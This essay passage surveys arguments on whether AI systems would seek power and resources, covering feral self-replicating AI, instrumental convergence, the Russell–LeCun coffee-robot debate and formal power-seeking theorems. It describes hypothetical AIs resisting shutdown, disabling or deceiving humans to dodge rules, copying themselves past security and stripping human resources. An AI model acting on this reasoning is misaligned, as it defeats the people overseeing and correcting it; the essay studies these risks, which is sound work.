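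Regulators would need a way to tell when breeding was turning into an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that this distinction will be hard to use in regulation until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing both a model's abilities and the whole system in which it operates, to determine when it has become capable enough of evolving to need special controls.

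### What if AI systems reproduced without supervision?

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one scenario. They would expect selfish and dominance-seeking AI systems to emerge if systems copied themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, and competed for computing time and money over many generations. Such systems might resist anyone who tried to switch them off or reprogram them. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and breed on their own, and say it could pose a grave danger to human societies. In his later essay, Boudry finds it plausible that this will happen at some point, by accident or on purpose.

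Müller and colleagues think some of the necessary abilities already exist. They cite a 2025 paper by Pan and colleagues as evidence that AI systems have replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and a 2026 paper by Air and colleagues as evidence that they have exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorisation. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour. A system that can copy itself once is still far from an evolving population, because its copies would have to keep finding computers to run on, avoid deletion long enough to make more copies, and pass on differences that affect how well they survive and replicate.

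If such a population became established, attempts to eliminate it could make it hardier, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. In the growth example, suppose security teams delete 20 percent of the variant's members each period. Its numbers fall by 4 percent a period, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. But if some members are harder to find and the teams delete only 5 percent of them, the number of these members grows by 14 percent a period, faster than the other agents' 10 percent. The teams would remove most of the original variant and leave the members that are best at hiding.

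Boudry doesn't think this would end in catastrophe. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He admits that humans are an exception among predators, since our ancestors drove several large species to extinction. But he argues that feral AIs would face well-behaved AIs working for humans, whereas the mammoths had no such help. This argument depends on the defenders being about as capable as the feral systems. A reader commented under the essay that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, so AI that started out docile might keep much of its docility. Hendrycks would presumably reply that AI generations can be very short, so selection would have plenty of time to remove that docility.

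### Copying as a means to an end

An AI could copy itself without any urge to reproduce. Hendrycks notes that it could do so to keep backups or to divide up a task. For example, an agent that can check 10,000 contracts in a week could check a million in that time by starting 99 copies of itself.

If all the copies are identical and stop when the work is done, no selection takes place. But some might keep running, perhaps because they have follow-up work or because nobody remembered to shut them down. Over time they might collect different notes and instructions and pass these on to any copies they start. The copies most inclined to start new ones would then become more common, for the same reason as the variant in the growth example.

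This could happen faster than in animals, because an agent can immediately pass on what it has learned, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he built at work. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute that publicised the paper on evolvable AI, stresses this difference and reports the paper's recommendation that AI reproduction remain under complete, centralised human control. This matters for the peace argument because a system with no desire to reproduce can still come under reproductive pressure, which can begin with copies it made for some other reason.

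### One superintelligence or many

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks competition for computing power could start selection among AI systems. In BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), he imagines two chatbots, one slightly more self-interested than the other. The more self-interested one takes more data centres to make itself smarter. Once evolution starts, he says, "the most competitive one wins, and we will be left in the dust". According to Gardels, the editor-in-chief of Noema Magazine, Hinton had similarly argued a few months earlier, in the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024), that competition between superintelligences would reward the most aggressive ones.

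Hinton's example starts with a chatbot that is already self-interested, so it shows how selection could amplify a small difference but not how that difference arises. Hinton attributes it to developers, who build some self-preservation into chatbots to keep them working when a data centre has problems. This trait is much more modest than a desire for more data centres, and he doesn't explain how one would become the other.

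By 2026 Hinton was putting more emphasis on competition between companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports his view that the race to build the smartest AI will produce "things that aren't nice beings towards us", much as conflict between bands of chimps left humans loyal to their own group and nasty to others. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that language models are not beings, only "interactive fiction" trained to predict what real beings say. Even if Marcus is right, selection could still act on language models, as it does on browsers, which are not beings either.

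Boudry and Friederich doubt that a superintelligence would tolerate blind evolution. They argue that something far smarter than humans would presumably design its own successors and have more control over its development than we have ever had over ours. This is convincing if there is only one superintelligence. If there are several, each can control its own design but not what the others do. Suppose ten of them share the world's computers and nine are content with what they have. If the tenth keeps expanding, it will end up with most of the computers unless the others stop it. They could agree on limits and enforce them, but they would face the same coordination problem that human companies and governments face now.

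The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a related worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), that unchecked evolution among advanced minds could favour efficient competitors over beings with lives worth living. He thought preventing this might require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. A superintelligence with no rivals could play that role. It would face no selection from competitors, and it could check its copies against the original to keep them from diverging.

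Hendrycks thinks a world with many advanced AIs is more likely. Companies, armies and individuals want systems for different purposes, several systems can work in parallel, and he expects abilities to improve gradually across many of them instead of leaping ahead in one.

Even a superintelligence with no remaining rivals might be a product of selection. In Hinton's example, the chatbot that takes data centres fastest wins, and it could keep that habit after its last rival is gone. A superintelligence that one laboratory built far ahead of everyone else would not have been through such a contest.

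## Would an AI with no competitive drive still want resources?

Suppose one laboratory builds a superintelligence far ahead of everyone else. As the peace argument assumes, it has no rivals, has never been through selection and has picked up no taste for rivalry from human text. People who believe in instrumental convergence expect even this machine to seek energy, matter and computers, because these would help it pursue whatever goal it had.

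### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with no competitive drive would still want resources. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defined an intelligent system as one that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. The goal could be anything, and the system could run on neural networks, logical rules or something else. He used a chess robot as his example because few people can imagine one doing any harm.

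*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as it can against good players. The robot could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get both. Its goal gives it no reason to buy a computer rather than break into one. It can't win games while unplugged, so it also has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It might kill them, since nothing in its goal counts against murder. It would even resist an engineer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

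Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, objected that the word makes them sound like urges. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, and nobody would say they have a drive to file it. A machine could likewise acquire a power station because it helped with its other goals, without feeling any urge to have one.

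Audiences often told Omohundro that his argument applied only to systems that had evolved. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, replied that it applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies and committees. He accepted that some "perverse" goals are exceptions, such as turning oneself off. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds the goal of using as few resources as possible. Convergence is therefore a claim about most goals, and mathematicians have since tried to work out how large that majority is.

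Omohundro also assumed that advanced systems would come to behave like the rational agents of economic theory, which give every outcome a score and choose the action with the highest expected score. He thought this because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever and be no better off. He expected that a system able to rewrite itself would remove such flaws, even if nobody was exploiting them. Bostrom was more cautious, because an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them. If real AI systems pursue their goals only loosely, they will have weaker reasons to acquire resources than the chess robot does.

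### What the resources are for

Bostrom discussed five instrumental goals that he expected to be useful across a wide range of final goals and situations: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence might keep acquiring resources even if it didn't compete for status, mates or influence. People collect far more than they need to live on, much of it for those reasons. An objection close to the peace argument infers that a superintelligence without such motives would stop at a modest level, perhaps with enough computers to run its own mind. Bostrom called this inference "entirely unwarranted" because the value of resources depends on what their owner can make with them, and mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything.

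A machine that calculates the digits of pi, an example from Bostrom, has a very different goal from one that tries to keep a single forest exactly as it is.

| | Use to the pi machine | Use to the forest machine |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Runs its processors for longer | Runs pumps and patrol drones |
| Matter | Becomes more processors and memory | Becomes sensors and firefighting equipment |
| Computation | Produces more digits | Predicts storms, pests and fires |
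| Security | Keeps anyone from stopping the calculation | Keeps loggers out |

The pi machine could use any amount of all four. Bostrom argues that even the forest machine, which cares about only one small place, would have reasons to collect resources from far beyond it, because it could use them to work out better ways of looking after the forest and to build stronger defences. Each addition would help less than the one before, but if self-copying probes did the collecting, each would also take less effort to get, so the machine might never have a good reason to stop.

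Either machine could come into conflict with people without enjoying power or disliking them, because people live on land and use energy that it could use for something else, and because they might interfere with it. How often this would happen depends partly on how plentiful resources are.

### Bostrom's qualifications

The thesis applies only where an agent gains more than it loses by acquiring resources. An agent may lack the technology to get resources easily or to turn them into anything useful. It may also have equally powerful competitors, and if they have already claimed everything within reach, it may gain nothing by trying to expand. Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how a superintelligence would behave if it thought others might exist.

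He lists several reasons why a superintelligence without rivals might choose not to develop a technology, and most apply equally to acquiring resources. It might have no use for them, have committed itself to leaving them alone, or have a final goal that rules out taking them. It might also be too impatient to invest. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one period later is worth now. Suppose a solar farm costs 1 unit today and returns 10 units in 20 years. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, the return is worth 10 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 3.6 units today, so the machine builds the farm. With a factor of 0.85, the return is worth only about 0.4 units, so the machine doesn't. But impatience isn't always good for humans, because an impatient machine would have less reason to build its own power station but could still have a reason to take one that was already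 running.

Convergence also doesn't let us predict exactly what a superintelligence would do. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the forum LessWrong, compares it to a very strong chess player, whose victory is easier to predict than her moves. Someone who doesn't know whether a machine maximises paperclips or diamonds can still guess that it will seek more matter, energy and computation.

An AI that behaves well only as a means to an end might not stay peaceful. Bostrom's pi machine might cooperate with people for years because cooperating produced the most digits of pi. If it found that it could calculate more digits by destroying people, it would stop cooperating.

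### The coffee robot

In 2019, LeCun posted on Facebook a Scientific American article he had written with Zador, and several well-known AI researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Elliot Olds, a commenter, began by pointing out that an AI with the goal of making money on the stock market would resist shutdown, and said he had never seen LeCun address this.

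Stuart Russell then described a toy model, a Markov decision process, in which an agent chooses actions step by step and collects rewards. The robot in the model is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the robot's best strategy is always to press the button, however unlikely the human is to act. The robot doesn't need hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct to do this.

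Let the coffee be worth 1 to the robot, let p be the chance that the human switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee, and let c be the value the robot loses by disabling the human. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected value is 1 − p. If it disables the human, it is sure to deliver the coffee and gets 1 − c. Disabling the human is better for the robot exactly when c is less than p. In Russell's model, pressing the button has no penalty, so c is 0 and the robot does better by disabling the human whenever p is above 0.

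Zador questioned whether killing everyone was the optimal solution. He argued that a robot that killed people would risk retaliation, and that people could build other robots to protect themselves. A robot powerful enough not to fear this would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch. He compared killing everyone to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but hardly the natural answer. Russell replied that he had only said what was optimal in the model he had defined, and that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid.

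Retaliation raises c. If the robot has a 30 percent chance of losing the coffee because other people fight back, c is 0.3, and attacking makes no sense when the chance of being switched off is only 1 percent. This is a good reason for a weak robot to behave, but a much weaker one for a superintelligence, which might expect to win or to act unnoticed. The force field is the better reply for a very powerful machine. Such a machine would choose the easiest way to protect itself, which need not involve hurting anybody. But humans would then survive without being able to control it, and their safety would depend on what else it needed.

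LeCun preferred to raise c by design. He thought people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and he compared this to building a car without brakes. The Scientific American article had made a similar point by citing Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human. If the robot's objective subtracts 10 for disabling a human, c is at least 10. Since p can't be more than 1, a robot that gains 1 for fetching a coffee will never disable a human to fetch it.

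But a fixed penalty can be too small for a bigger task. For a task worth V, the robot compares the penalty c with p × V. The table assumes that p is 1 percent.

| Case | p × V | c | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, free button | 0.01 | 0 | Disables the human |
| Coffee, 30 percent chance of losing to retaliation | 0.01 | 0.3 | Leaves the human alone |
| Coffee, penalty of 10 | 0.01 | 10 | Leaves the human alone |
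| Task worth 1,000,000, penalty of 10 | 10,000 | 10 | Disables the human |

Retaliation doesn't have this weakness, because a robot that loses the fight loses the whole task, and that loss is larger when the task is more valuable. Developers could get the same effect by making the penalty grow with the task's value or by forbidding the act outright, though they would still have to define which acts are forbidden.

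LeCun also argued that instrumental goals motivate behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. If they were stronger, he reasoned, orangutans and other non-social animals would try to dominate each other. An advocate of convergence could answer that an orangutan has little to gain from ruling other orangutans and probably doesn't make long-term plans to do so, while a superintelligence would be better at noticing what was useful to it.

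### How hard is it to write the safeguards?

The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines whose values differ from ours. Russell replied that people do it all the time. The usual method in AI is to choose a fixed objective and build a system that optimises it. For example, social media companies built systems to maximise clicks, and the systems did so in ways that harmed things the companies had left out of the objective.

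LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since also stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his point, because the company had given the wrong objective to a platform that wasn't very intelligent but reached billions of people. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of engineers noticing a bad side effect and fixing it, as they had when early airliners lost their wings. He thought he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict all the effects of an objective, so people must be able to change it. He thought their main disagreement was about whether anyone would accidentally build something very powerful with a bad objective that they couldn't change.

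The coffee robot illustrates Russell's worry. Suppose its developers penalise injuring or disabling people. The robot can still lock the kitchen door from the inside, which keeps the human away from the switch and incurs no penalty. If they penalise locking doors, it might send the human a false message about a fire on another floor. Each new rule raises c for one action, but the robot looks for the lowest-c action that no rule covers. An AI that was better than its developers at finding such actions would be especially hard to constrain this way.

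LeCun's plan to update the objective would let developers correct mistakes as they found them, provided the machine allowed it. But an update that would make the robot stop trying to get the coffee threatens that goal just as the off switch does, so the same comparison between p and c applies. Facebook's ranking system had no means of resisting engineers, but a superintelligence might, so its original objective would need to include a reason to accept corrections.

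The debaters discussed two ways to avoid needing a complete list of rules. Russell favoured machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore avoid disturbing anything whose value is unclear. LeCun wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that people could teach machines to behave as they teach children. If a machine became too clever for human teachers, he thought an equally powerful AI could set its objectives. Bengio liked the idea of learning values but pointed out that learned judges tend to be biased and that training a system against a fixed judge goes wrong.

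Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of solving the problem, while Russell wasn't willing to take the remaining risk. Bengio thought a solution was possible but not certain, and he worried that as systems became more powerful, mistakes would do more damage and leave less time to react.

LeCun has kept his position. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he said in 2025 that future systems would have objectives and built-in guardrails that made them safe by construction, and he compared the risk to that of flying. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* disputes this for his own proposed design, arguing that several of the cost functions he wants to build in would work directly against keeping the machine controllable and well disposed to people.

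### Goals that can be finished

LeCun first replied to Russell that once the robot has brought the coffee, it no longer has a reason to protect itself, so people can turn it off. The chess robot differs because it can always play another game. Fetching one cup of coffee looks like a clear example of a bounded goal, which is one that a limited amount of resources can fully satisfy.

But a robot that tries to make success as likely as possible may keep working after the coffee arrives. Suppose it is 99.9 percent sure that it has put the right drink on the right desk, and another check would make it 99.99 percent sure. Since the coffee is worth 1, this check is worth 0.0009. A further check, to reach 99.999 percent, would be worth 0.00009. If each check costs 0.0001 in electricity, the robot does the first check and stops. If checks cost nothing, it never stops, and it will have a use for better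 instruments and more computers.

Bostrom made this point about a machine with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips. He attached the same condition, which people often leave out when they repeat the example. The machine keeps acquiring resources only if doing so has no relevant downside and it has nothing better to do. A designer can remove its reason to continue by penalizing it for everything it uses, or by ending the task at a deadline or a chosen level of confidence, and LeCun's reply then succeeds. But the penalty has to cover every resource. If it covers only electricity from the office meter, the robot can still use the supply next door without penalty.

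Even a perfectly designed stopping rule applies only once the task is finished. The robot could still disable someone on the way to the kitchen, which is the stage Russell was talking about. A bounded goal can also be enormous, such as curing every case of a disease. And few people would buy a robot to fetch a single coffee. If its job is to fetch coffee every morning, or to keep an office running, it has a reason to avoid being shut down.

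Another proposal is to build a satisficing system, which accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. If the robot is told to find a plan with at least a 95 percent chance of delivering the coffee, and walking to the kitchen has a 97 percent chance, it can stop looking and go. It has no reason to take over the building to raise its chance by another 2.99 percentage points.

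A robot that needs only a 95 percent chance of getting coffee has no reason to avoid building a second AI that maximises that chance, because that plan would also meet the target. Which plan the robot chooses depends on which it finds first or how it breaks ties. A preference for the easiest plan would solve the problem for coffee, because walking is easier than building an AI. But for a task like curing a disease, the easiest plan might be to build a more powerful system and hand over the job. That system could then pursue the cure without limit. Omohundro similarly warned that machines with a built-in aversion to changing themselves could build other agents to do what they wouldn't do themselves.

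Satisficing is therefore more promising for modest tasks with well-known solutions than for the tasks people would most want a superintelligence to do. A designer could prohibit the system from creating other agents, but would then need to define "agent", which poses much the same problem as defining "harm".

### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

The discussion so far has assumed that the designer chooses the AI's goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that developers will have that choice. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that current methods could give a superintelligence a huge variety of final goals that researchers can hardly predict or shape. They imagine a superintelligence that cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things",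 none of which goes best if humans are alive, happy and free.

Bounded goals are harder to rely on when a machine has many preferences. Suppose it has 300, and each has a 1 percent chance of being open-ended, meaning that more resources could always satisfy it better. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one preference is open-ended is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Once the machine has satisfied all the others, it can devote its remaining resources to that one. By the same reasoning, a machine with many preferences might have one for leaving humans in peace. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rule out a superintelligence that cares about people, but they don't expect one to emerge from a race between developers who can't control what their systems value.

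They also argue that the machine would have a more urgent reason to interfere with humans, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another. A rival might force it to share the universe's resources, or might destroy it, so the machine would want to act before the rival appeared. And they expect the machine to prefer quick plans, since a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century.

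A superintelligence would have a motive to stop people from building rivals even if there were plenty of land and energy for everyone. Killing people is only one way to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that it might instead become so strong that no later superintelligence could threaten it. It would then have less to fear from humans, though it could still want their resources.

### Would a real AI pursue its goals this hard?

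LeCun's last objection in 2019 was that almost no AI system was autonomous. Developers trained systems in advance, and the systems then carried out their tasks without using the objective again. He said nobody had a good design for a machine that could come up with new strategies in the real world.

That objection has become weaker as companies have built agents that work for hours on their own. If a programmer asks an agent to repair some software and the first attempt fails, she wants it to try something else, find a missing file and perhaps rent a larger server. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle is less useful, so developers have a commercial reason to train and keep persistent ones, even if they don't want an AI that seeks power. But the better an agent is at getting past obstacles, which sometimes include people, the more closely it resembles the agents in Omohundro's argument.

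In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains how training on varied tasks might teach a model to seek power. A model that learns to write apps, prove theorems and design drugs may find that gaining power helps with all of them. It could then seek power in the real world, either out of a general tendency or because it reaches the same conclusion with each new task.

Amodei doesn't think this outcome is inevitable. He says the argument assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal with complete consistency. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from. Training can also teach a model how to do a task, so it doesn't have to work out every method from the goal alone. A conscientious accountant, for example, may work on a difficult problem all night without considering robbing a bank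 to pay for help. Still, Amodei takes seriously a weaker version of the argument, which is that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, some of those behaviours may be destructive, and models become more consistent as they learn to do longer tasks.

A Human Progress essayist raised a related objection in reply to a reader. He wrote that models that resist shutdown in one experiment comply perfectly in another with different wording, so they seem to be responding to the immediate situation rather than pursuing an overarching goal of staying alive. Google's shutdown experiment with Gemini supports him, though a model that resists only to finish its task behaves much like the coffee robot. These models so far lack a goal that they defend across many different situations.

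By 2026 Bengio, who had summed up both sides in the Facebook debate, was warning about such behaviour. In a note quoted in Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)*, he called staying in operation and gaining control "stepping stones toward almost any other goal". Earlier that year he told Fortune (2026) that he had become very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals. His proposed system, Scientist AI, would explain and predict the world instead of acting in it. If it really had no goals of its own, it would have no instrumental reason to acquire anything, but people who wanted an agent to do work for them would still have to build something else.

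## Do the formal results show that most goals lead to taking resources?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued mostly in ordinary prose, which makes it hard to tell what a machine must be like for their conclusion to hold. Several researchers have since turned the argument into mathematics. Their theorems describe ideal agents, which always choose the best plan open to them. Much of the dispute is about how far results about such agents apply to the AI systems people train.

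### A world divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents the model closest to the peace argument. The paper examines when an agent would take resources from a place it cares nothing about, such as the part of the universe where humans live.

Their world consists of regions, each of which is in some state. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region. It also has a pool of resources to divide among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. A resource can be anything that gives the agent more actions to choose from, so a technology counts, and so does the means of travelling to a distant region. When the agent stops, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores:

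U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ is the score the agent gives it. An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a way of exploiting a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns everything it borrows and also yields something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually return more energy than it took to make them. The two researchers proved three theorems:

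- Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that its best plan leaves idle. Then at least one of its best plans exploits the region.
- If the extra resources would also let the agent achieve a higher score elsewhere, all of its best plans exploit the region.
- If the agent does care about the region, all of its best plans still exploit it when the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

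The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect anyone who already agrees with Omohundro to find the results trivial. But the theorems can also help his critics see which conditions would have to fail for the agent to leave a region alone.

### A two-region example

Suppose Bostrom's pi machine keeps its computers in region A, and humans live in region H. The machine has 10 units of energy, and each unit it spends on computing adds 1 to its score. It is indifferent to what happens in H, but it could spend 2 units to extract 6 more from there. It scores 10 if it leaves H alone and 10 − 2 + 6 = 14 if it extracts the energy.

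| Case | Score if it leaves H alone | Score if it strips H | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction costs 2 | 10 | 14 | Strips H |
| Humans resist, so extraction costs 9 | 10 | 7 | Leaves H alone |
| Extraction costs 2, and the machine loses 3 points if H is ruined | 10 | 11 | Strips H |
| Extraction costs 2, and the machine loses 5 points if H is ruined | 10 | 9 | Leaves H alone |
| Extraction costs 2, but the machine can use only 10 units | 10 | 10 | Could do either |

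Suppose that stripping H yields Y energy and uses C, and that a machine's concern for H is worth D points. If the machine can use all the energy it gets, it strips H whenever Y − C is greater than D. This condition doesn't depend on hatred or rivalry. A machine with no competitive motives has a D of 0, so only the energy needed for extraction can protect H from it.

The last row describes a bounded goal. The machine neither gains nor loses by stripping H, so the first theorem applies but the second does not. As with the coffee robot's extra checks, even a slight downside would stop the machine from doing it.

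The model can also be used to test an idea that Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute to Tipler, that the machine would ignore humans because there is so much energy elsewhere. If we add a third region, a lifeless asteroid belt that yields 1,000 units and takes none to exploit, the machine scores 1,010 without H and 1,014 with it, so it still strips H. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that Tipler would need to show that exploiting the Earth takes more resources than it yields. They find that implausible, because a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 100 million joules in living matter.

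This conclusion relies on two features of the model. The agent can act in every region at once, and only the final state counts, so it loses nothing by coming back for the last 4 units later. A machine that was impatient, or that could manage only a few projects at a time, might never act in H. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention other simplifications. Their model divides space into regions, though real space has no such borders, and their agent stands outside the world it acts on, so they can represent the agent's destruction only crudely.

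### Is it enough for the machine to care a little?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world made of bits to show what happens when an agent does care about the human region. Each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can gain one unit of energy by burning a bit, which permanently turns that bit into an X. It can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It tries to end up with as many 1s as possible, and it may value 1s in some regions more than in others.

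Suppose the human region reads 0110, as the humans prefer, and the only other region reads 0000. If the agent gives the human region no weight, it burns all four of that region's bits and uses the energy to turn the other region into 1111. If it values both regions equally, the best it can do is burn three of the 0s and turn the other three into 1s. The human region might then read 1111 or X11X, but it can't stay 0110, because the agent cares about the region but not about what the humans value in it.

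In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that results like these give little support to predictions of catastrophe. The designers in this toy world presumably choose the weights, and he points out that they could give the human region a large one, so the agent would move resources into it. That would protect the humans from having their region burned for fuel, though they would still end up with 1111. He also suggests having the machine estimate how likely people are to judge an action non-catastrophic, and making it ignore any action whose estimate falls below a threshold.

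Thorstad doesn't dispute the theorems about indifferent agents. He finds them unsurprising, and remarks that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. Someone who expects a superintelligence to leave humans alone merely because it has no urge to compete is denying what Thorstad finds obvious, that an agent may destroy things it doesn't care about when doing so is useful. His doubts about catastrophe rest on the possibility that the machine will care about people, which the peace argument wasn't supposed to require.

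### Turner's definition of power

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say what an agent with a given goal will do, but showing what most goals lead to requires comparing goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, partly to find out whether fears of power-seeking machines merely project human traits onto AI, as LeCun, Zador and Pinker believe.

Their agent, like Russell's coffee robot, lives in a Markov decision process, here with a finite number of states. Its goal is a reward function, which lists how much every state is worth. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they measure the power of a state by how well an ideal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

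POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from state s, with later rewards discounted by the factor γ. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose a robot can go through one of two doors. The left door leads to the off state, which it can never leave. The right door leads to a corridor, and from there it can enter either a library or a workshop, where it must stay. Each of these three final states has a random reward between 0 and 1. The off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. The corridor has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws, because the robot can pick the room with the higher reward. The corridor has more power even though the rewards are assigned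 without favouring any state.

### The symmetry argument

Suppose the rewards for the three final states are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, but we don't know which state has which reward. There are six ways to assign them. For a very patient robot, only the final state matters, so it heads for the one with reward 0.9. That is the off state in two of the six cases, so the robot avoids being switched off in the other four.

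Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a reward function makes switching off the best choice, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for the library makes going right the best choice. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours staying on, so goals that favour shutdown can't be the majority. They are a minority because some goals favour the workshop over both other states. If the robot had 999 rooms to choose from instead of two, switching off would be best in only 1 case out of 1,000.

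This is why Turner and colleagues expect most reward functions to favour staying alive in Pac-Man, even those unrelated to the game's usual score. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others.

The argument is strongest for patient agents. A robot with a discount factor of 0 looks only one step ahead, so it compares the off state with the corridor, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward.

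Even a patient agent doesn't always go where it would have the most power. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between two routes. The first leads to a state where the agent has a power of 3/4 and can reach any of three final states. The second leads to a state where it has a power of 2/3 and can reach only two of them. But the second route is best for two-thirds of random goals, because the first would be a detour.

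The theorems cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but not taking resources from others, since the model has only one agent. Turner and colleagues expect patient ideal agents to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they call this a conjecture and say they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers others. They also say their results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power.

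### How many ways are there to be switched off?

The robot avoids being switched off in most cases because there are two ways to stay on and only one way to be off. But if it can leave a note on the door before it shuts down, there are two ways to be off, with a note and without one, and still two ways to stay on. If rewards are random, the robot then prefers some way of being off in half of all cases. If it can choose between ten notes or none, it has eleven ways to be off, and it prefers one of them in 11 out of 13 cases. So the result depends on how finely we divide the states.

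Thorstad makes a similar objection by replacing the off state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless inside its own processor, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there.

He thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them alike. But then counting states is little help in predicting what the agent will do, including whether it will avoid shutdown. Or they could accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, in which case developers could make an AI harmless by telling it about Dreamland.

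This is a serious objection to counting states, but it has less force against Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who don't rely on such a count. The pi machine has no more use for a thousand ways of counting sheep than for one, because none of them produces digits of pi. It can use the energy in region H no matter how we divide up the states. The case that a superintelligence would take resources is therefore stronger if we start with goals that need things from the outside world and ask what those things are.

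### Random desires without a wish to survive

J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, imagined an agent with randomly selected desires and used decision theory to work out which choices those desires would favour. Thorstad reports that Gallow found biases towards keeping options open, keeping one's current goals and leaving less to chance. Gallow also argued that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

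He did not find a bias towards self-preservation, but Turner and colleagues concluded that ideal agents tend to avoid shutdown. The two results could both be correct, because Turner and colleagues' result depends on treating shutdown as a single final state. An agent with random desires may care about what happens after it is gone, and the world could go on without it in many ways.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) replies to Gallow by setting random desires aside and arguing from the goal itself, as Omohundro did with the chess robot. He argues that an agent that must be running to achieve its goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, whatever share of possible goals require this. Clark accepts Gallow's point about strength, writing that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". A machine's reason to avoid shutdown may be too weak to affect what it does.

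The reply works because Clark limits his claim to agents that treat their goal as settled, and so never take a human's decision to stop them as evidence that they are making a mistake. A claim about resources can be limited in the same way. The pi machine has a use for more energy whatever most goals are like, but we still need to know whether anyone will build a machine with that kind of goal.

### Near-absolute power

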